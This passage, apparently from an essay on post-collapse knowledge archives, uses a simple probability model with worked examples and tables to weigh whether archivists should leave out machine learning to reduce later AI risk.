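People who rediscover the methods for themselves still build AI, only later, so any good or harm from that delay belongs in r₀. The complete archive scores

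(1 − f)(1 − r₁),

and the archive with the omission scores

(1 − f − c)(1 − h × r₀ − (1 − h) × r₁).

For example, let f = 0.1, r₁ = 0.3, r₀ = 0.25 and h = 0.05. The complete archive then scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.630. With an omission, the second bracket rises slightly, from 0.7 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.7025.

Leaving out all computing would do a lot of damage, so let c be 0.01. The score is then 0.89 × 0.7025 ≈ 0.625, which is worse than the complete archive's score. Leaving out only machine learning would do much less damage, so let c be 0.0005. The score is then 0.8995 × 0.7025 ≈ 0.632, which is slightly better than the complete archive's.

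The two versions score the same when

c = (1 − f) × h(r₁ − r₀) ÷ (1 − r₁ + h(r₁ − r₀)) ≈ 0.003.

With these inputs, an omission is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that recovery fails. Even then, leaving out machine learning leads to a better outcome in only about two cases in a thousand, which is a weak reason to override the default of letting survivors decide for themselves.

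### Choosing the numbers

A value of 0.1 for f may be too hopeful for a severe collapse. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues tentatively expect that survivors who lost farming would eventually recover it, but consider it about as likely as not that they would recover industry. The industrial revolution happened only once, in Britain, although other societies had advanced learning and large trading networks. Survivors would also lack the most easily mined coal and ores. But they could build hydroelectric dams, salvage steel from ruined cities, and see from the ruins what was possible.

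If f is 0.5, the break-even value of c falls from 0.0032 to 0.0018, because fewer societies get far enough to benefit from safer AI. Baum and colleagues think industry is most likely to return in the first few generations, while people still think scientifically. If they are right, an omission that slows those generations could do more harm than the delay alone. They add that survivors might blame industry for the catastrophe and reject it, which would raise f and make rebuilt AI less likely.

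The guesses for c and h are partly connected. If survivors soon find another copy of the missing chapters, the omission does less harm as well as less good. Suppose it does harm only when it holds. Then h drops out of the comparison, and the omission is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.06 to the chance of failure in those cases, which is a much easier test to pass.

But omitting computing can cause harm long before anyone is able to build AI. People repairing water pumps need to know about computing in the first decade. If a textbook turns up after 60 years, the omission could already have done most of its damage, and anyone who wants to build AI would still get the knowledge in plenty of time.

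Averages can also mislead in the other direction, because an omission is most likely to hold after a severe collapse, when recovery is also most likely to fail. Suppose one collapse in ten is severe, and that after a severe one recovery fails 55% of the time and an omission holds 41% of the time. After the other nine in ten, those figures are 5% and 1%. The averages across all collapses are still 0.1 and 0.05, as in the first example, but the break-even value of c falls from 0.0032 to 0.0019. It is safer to work through each kind of collapse separately and then combine the results.

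### How the answer changes

The next table gives the break-even value of c as a percentage, with f still at 0.1 and r₁ at 0.3. An omission is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of failure by less than that value.

| Risk from AI if the omission holds (r₀) | h = 1% | h = 5% | h = 20% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.19% | 0.95% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.32% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
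| 0.29 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.26% | 0.64% |
| 0.35 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

For small values, doubling either h or the gap between r₁ and r₀ roughly doubles the break-even point, the most harm an archivist can accept.

The last row covers a compute overhang, in which survivors find the methods late, when they already have powerful chips. Here r₀ is higher than r₁, so leaving out machine learning makes AI more dangerous, and the expected harm grows with the chance that the omission holds. With h at 5% and c at 0.0005, the omission scores 0.627, below the complete archive's 0.630. With h at 50%, it scores 0.607.

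An archivist who can't tell whether a delay would help or hurt can average the possible values of r₀. If r₀ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.35, the average is 0.30, the same as r₁, so omission brings no benefit and even a very small c rules it out. If the lower figure has a 60% chance and the higher one 40%, the average is 0.29, and omitting machine learning scores only about 0.0001 more than including it. The case for omission therefore depends heavily on being fairly confident that a delay would make AI safer.

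Archivists should also compare leaving the knowledge out with including it alongside safeguards. In the first example, a warning or a set of failure reports would match the benefit of leaving out machine learning if it reduced r₁ from 0.300 to 0.298. This small reduction is enough because the safeguard can help wherever people read it, while the omission helps only in the 5% of cases where it holds. A warning could also make things worse by attracting people to AI, but if archivists expect it to help at all, it is probably the better choice when other copies are common.

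### Deaths during a slower recovery

The score is the same for a society that recovers in 300 years as for one that recovers in 200, although many more people might die in the slower recovery. Suppose that leaving out computing delays modern hospitals by ten years in a society of 10 million, and that five more people in every thousand die each year without them. The delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths, even if the society later handled AI perfectly.

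How much this matters depends partly on ethics. Baum and colleagues point out that some theories value people in the distant future as much as people alive now, while others discount the future or count only people who already exist. Someone who values present and future people equally might accept many early deaths for a small reduction in the risk of a later catastrophe. The first example doesn't require that choice, because leaving out computing scores worse even before counting the deaths. Leaving out machine learning causes few early deaths, so they make less difference in that example.

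### Natural hazards during the delay

A delay could also expose people to natural disasters that advanced AI might have helped them survive. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humanity has survived to set upper limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

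Only a species that survived could do this calculation, which might make the risk look too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, correcting for it raised the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias was severe only if they assumed that humans had almost no chance of becoming able to study their own past much sooner than they did, which the researchers found implausible.

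The highest of these limits gives a 0.14% chance of natural extinction over a 20-year delay, and the lowest gives about 0.002%. The delay happens only if the omission holds, so with h at 5%, even the highest limit adds 0.007 percentage points. This is far less than the 0.05 percentage points already assumed for c when an archive leaves out machine learning.

A natural disaster could ruin a recovery without killing everyone, though. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that a volcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material about once every 17,000 years, which is a chance of about 0.1% in 20 years and 0.6% in a century. Such an eruption might leave most of humanity alive but starve a small society with little stored food.

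The limits also don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers our ancestors didn't face, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think are probably greater. Suppose survivors have nuclear weapons and face a 0.1% risk each year of a war that ends their recovery. A 20-year delay would add about 2 percentage points of risk, cancelling two-fifths of the 5-point reduction in AI risk in the first example. This assumes that advanced AI would end the danger of nuclear war as soon as it arrived. If AI wouldn't change that danger, the delay adds no risk, and if AI would make war more likely, the delay reduces the risk.

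### Models of repeated collapse

Published models of collapse and recovery could in principle supply some of these numbers. Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures, and they discuss archives such as Dartnell's, which they call "recovery kits". Two of their model's settings describe rebuilding. The recovery delay is the dormant period after a collapse, and the recovery fraction is the share of its original resources that a society then gets back.

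They suggest that recovery kits could raise the recovery fraction, and that clearer communication with future people could shorten the delay, because survivors would lose time working out a kit they couldn't understand. In their tests, the recovery fraction and how fast people used up resources usually had the largest effects on how a society fared. In one future designed around repeated collapses, a recovery fraction of 0.15 or less led to three collapses in 1,000 years, while 0.6 led to one.

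This is weaker evidence for archives than it appears. In the equations, the recovery fraction restores resources, not knowledge. A separate setting, the share of technology that survives a collapse, is closer to what an archive preserves. Blanco and colleagues left it out of their sensitivity tests because it had a negligible effect. A large effect was unlikely because the model counts a society as active whenever it has resources, however primitive its technology.

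The model uses a fixed yearly hazard, so it also leaves out any danger from restored knowledge. Including that danger might give very different results. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a society has a 63% chance of meeting at least one hazard in 1,000 active years. If restored knowledge doubled the yearly risk, the chance would be 86%.

*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives users more freedom by letting them choose the probability that civilization moves from one state to another. The states include pre-industrial, industrial and "perils", the period when people have technology that could destroy their society but no self-sustaining settlements elsewhere, such as on other planets. Arepo separates our own period of perils from later ones, partly because later societies could learn from at least one disaster and from an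 earlier civilization's technology, but would have almost no fossil fuels.

A user who thinks an archive would make AI more dangerous can therefore raise the chance of disaster in later periods of perils, but has to do so by hand because the model doesn't link the amount of surviving knowledge to the level of risk. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* describes a more detailed calculator that lets users change how quickly each danger and each kind of progress develops after a collapse. They could represent a badly chosen archive by speeding up dangerous technology more than the progress that would eventually make people safe.

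The calculator's first version doesn't treat AI separately, although its author thinks AI differs from other threats. Nuclear weapons could remain dangerous for centuries, but the author expects advanced AI to lead fairly quickly to extinction, lasting safety, or a world much like ours with another powerful tool. The five-number calculation similarly treats AI as a one-time risk rather than a yearly one.

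The calculator estimates the chance that humanity will eventually spread to other stars, or otherwise become secure, both from today and after a first collapse to pre-industrial life. The author's pessimistic inputs gave 0.38 from today and 0.22 after the collapse, and the optimistic ones gave 0.70 and 0.59. David Denkenberger, who co-founded a research group on feeding people after catastrophes, got 0.62 and 0.45. The author admits that the inputs are guesses, so these results show how much people disagree about recovery but don't establish what f should be.

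Such models are more useful as a reminder that survivors might get another chance. The first example treats an AI catastrophe as final. Suppose instead that people can start again after a share q of these catastrophes, with the same archive and the same odds each time. If r is the overall risk from AI, the chance of eventual success is the original score divided by

1 − (chance that recovery succeeds) × r × q.

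If people can recover from a second catastrophe one time in ten, the complete archive scores 0.647 and the one without machine learning scores 0.649. If they can recover half the time, the scores are 0.728 and 0.730. The archive without machine learning still scores higher, but its advantage falls from 0.0019 to 0.0012 because a second catastrophe lowers the scores less when people are more likely to recover from it.

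### Three archives

We now apply the calculation to three imaginary archives whose makers are considering whether to leave out machine learning. We keep r₁ at 0.3 and r₀ at 0.25, and the other inputs are again illustrative.

| | Village survival manual | National digital library | Thousand-year vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely readers | People in the first years after a collapse | Officials, engineers and teachers after a mild collapse | A few survivors' distant descendants |
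| f | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| c | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| h | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Score if included | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.350 |
| Score if omitted | 0.631 | 0.629 | 0.357 |

The village manual is a printed book of about 300 pages. Its value of c is negative because a chapter on machine learning would take pages from medicine, clean water or farming, so leaving that chapter out makes recovery slightly more likely. More than half of the small gain comes from this better use of space. The makers should therefore leave out machine learning and chip-making even if they aren't worried about AI. They should keep instructions for a simple radio if there is room, and add a page on isolating machines that might still be dangerous. They don't need to explain why AI is missing if the book makes clear that it covers only survival.

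The national digital library holds millions of documents on ordinary disks, and its staff keep copying them to new ones. It would be most useful soon after a mild collapse, when textbooks, programmers and other disks would still be common, so leaving out machine learning would almost never keep the knowledge from survivors. Removing it would also damage material on statistics, medical scanning and recent history. With these inputs, the break-even value of c is only about 0.00006, so the library should include machine learning.

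The archive's staff can do more good by organising the material than by withholding it. They could prepare an emergency collection that puts medicine, power and water first, and put reports of AI failures and dated alignment research next to the technical papers. The emergency collection could leave out the largest trained models, because they are a shortcut to AI and few survivors could run them. Any restrictions should apply only to the emergency collection, because students and researchers use the main one every day.

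The vault is the strongest case for omission. Its makers write on nickel or quartz for people who might find it after 1,000 years, when nearly all ordinary copies will have gone. Leaving out machine learning raises the score by 0.007, more than three times the gain in the first example. The break-even value of c is about 0.01, so the makers have some room for error. Leaving out all computing would still be a mistake if it raised the chance of failure by 0.03, since the score would fall to 0.336.

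A compute overhang would reverse the result for the vault. If r₀ were 0.35, leaving out machine learning would score only 0.342. The makers can reduce this danger by also leaving out advanced chip-making. If the two omissions together added 0.002 to the chance of failure, and r₀ went back to 0.25, the vault would score 0.356. The makers should still keep older chip-making and computing, and put an account of AI's failures where people will find it when they learn to build computers. A notice in the same place should explain what is missing.

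Other archives could still remove most of the benefit. If GitHub completes its plan to store its public projects in quartz, h might be closer to 0.05 than 0.3, and the gain would fall from 0.007 to about 0.001. The vault's makers therefore need to find out what other long-lived archives contain before they decide. They should also compare the omission with a good warning. To do as well, the warning would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 1.4 percentage points, and nobody knows whether a text could do that after 1,000 years.

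### Signs that the decision has gone wrong

An archivist can check for several mistakes before sealing an archive, and the staff of a maintained one can keep checking afterwards:

- Test readers get stuck in chapters that the archivist meant to keep. People with no outside help should try to build a radio or plan a vaccine trial from the archive. If they need something from the missing section, c is higher than the archivist thought.
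- The same box contains another copy. A Wikipedia download or a language model can undo the omission while leaving all its inconvenience.
- The omission keeps growing. An editor who starts with methods for training large models may go on to remove programming, then statistics, without new evidence that either is dangerous.
- The decision depends on one number that nobody can defend. If changing r₀ from 0.25 to 0.30 reverses it, the archivist should prefer a choice that people can undo.
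- Nobody recorded the reasons. Later staff can't tell whether a decision is out of date unless they know what its makers assumed about AI, chips and other archives.
- A complete archive makes AI easier to reach than basic medicine. Readers might find a working training program on the first disk but have to search for instructions on treating cholera.
- The safety material doesn't make sense to its readers. If people who understand computers but have never heard of AI can't explain the warning after reading it, the archivist has no reason to assume that it lowers r₁.
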